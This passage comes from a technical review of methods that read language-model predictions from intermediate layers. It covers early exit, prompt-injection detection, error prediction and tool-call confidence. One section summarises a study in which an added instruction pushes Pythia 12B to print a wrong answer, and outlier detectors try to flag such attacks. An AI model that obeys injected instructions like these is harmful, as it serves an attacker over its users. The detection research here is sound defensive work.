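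The newest model in either study is Llama 2 7B, from 2023. There is related evidence from newer systems, such as the multimodal models in *Senses Wide Shut* whose correct answers faded before the output, but it comes from a different task. Repeating the studies on current models would probably require a trained lens, since direct readings of intermediate layers now tend to become legible only near the final layer.

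*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) combines early exit with CALM-style threshold calibration to limit the harm from misleading prompts. Its guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, an assumption that an attacker can break.

### Detecting prompt injections

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model ignore its instructions and follow an attacker's. Belrose and colleagues tested whether such attacks produce unusual prediction trajectories. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer. At every layer, they recorded the lens's log-probability for each possible answer. They fitted an outlier detector only to trajectories from prompts without attacks, then used it to score new prompts.

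The baseline measures how far the hidden state at the middle layer is from its usual range, using only that layer and no lens. The table gives AUROC for this baseline and for one of the two outlier detectors tested.

| Task | Tuned-lens trajectory | Logit-lens trajectory | Middle hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
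| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens trajectory and the baseline were both nearly perfect on five tasks. The trajectory did better only on ARC-Challenge, and the baseline did better on MC TACO and SciQ. A simple measurement of one hidden state was usually enough for this attack.

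It is also unclear how much the trajectory improves detection over the final output alone. The trajectory includes the last layer's answer probabilities, which the attack changed drastically on some tasks. On BoolQ, for example, accuracy fell from 67% to zero. A detector that used only the final probabilities might have done as well, but Belrose and colleagues do not report one. The attack message was also almost the same every time, so these results provide little evidence about attacks with varied wording.

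### Predicting errors from token ranks

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, used logit-lens trajectories to predict whether Qwen3 0.6B would get the next token right. Its score combines how steadily the token's rank improves, how early the token enters the top 100 and the share of layers at which it is in the top 10. On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, the score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for final-layer confidence.

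However, the score tracks the rank of the correct next token, which a user would not know in advance. If the model's final prediction is right, the correct token must be in the top ten at the last layer, so the score already contains some information about whether the prediction is right. Rathi also chose the weights using the full corpus, apparently including the tokens used for the test.

The comparison with final confidence may have a similar flaw. Among predictions with final confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, final confidence had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.601 for the trajectory. An AUROC of 0.837 is surprisingly high for a measure that varies so little within that range, but it would make sense if "confidence" meant the probability of the correct token, because any value above 0.5 would then guarantee a correct prediction. Neither AUROC is good evidence about detecting errors in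 use, because a fair test would follow the model's own top token on new text.

### Confidence in tool calls

A language model can act through tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as a request to delete a file. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses intermediate-layer readouts to estimate whether a call is correct. After the model writes a call, the method uses the logit lens to decode a version of the call from each layer and measures how similar each version is to the final call. A classifier combines these similarities with the model's own probability for the call. Unlike LayerLens, this method doesn't need the correct answer when it is in use.

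They also measured how useful the estimates are. A correct call earns 1 point, a wrong call loses a set penalty, and making no call scores 0. The best rule is to make a call only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeds penalty / (1 + penalty). With a penalty of 9, this threshold is 90%. The table gives the average score over a wide range of penalties.

| Model | Final confidence, recalibrated | With layer features, logistic regression | With layer features, random forest |
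|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.095 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best on all three models. But its calibration error was no lower than that of recalibrated final confidence, so it probably did better because it was better at separating correct calls from incorrect ones.

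The layer features therefore seem to provide information beyond the final output, but how much depends on the classifier. In logistic regression, adding them to final confidence raised the score on Llama 3 8B only from 0.120 to 0.125. The random forest did very badly with confidence alone, so comparing its scores with and without the layer features would exaggerate their value, and recalibrated confidence is a fairer baseline.

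The advantage disappeared when the classifier had to judge calls to a tool it had not seen in training, where it did about as well as recalibrated confidence. One possible reason is that the similarities help the classifier recognise each tool and learn how often the model's calls to it are wrong. A baseline that uses the tool's name and the final confidence would test this, but Subramani and colleagues did not include one. They also did not compare their method with a classifier trained directly on the hidden states.

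Kaplan compared the readout's confidence with a linear classifier on the same hidden state for early exit, where the task is to predict whether an early token will be acceptable. The readout's confidence had an AUROC of 0.78–0.85, and the classifier had 0.59–0.75. Token probabilities decoded from a hidden state can therefore predict reliability better than a simple probe does, although probes often did better for prompt injections.
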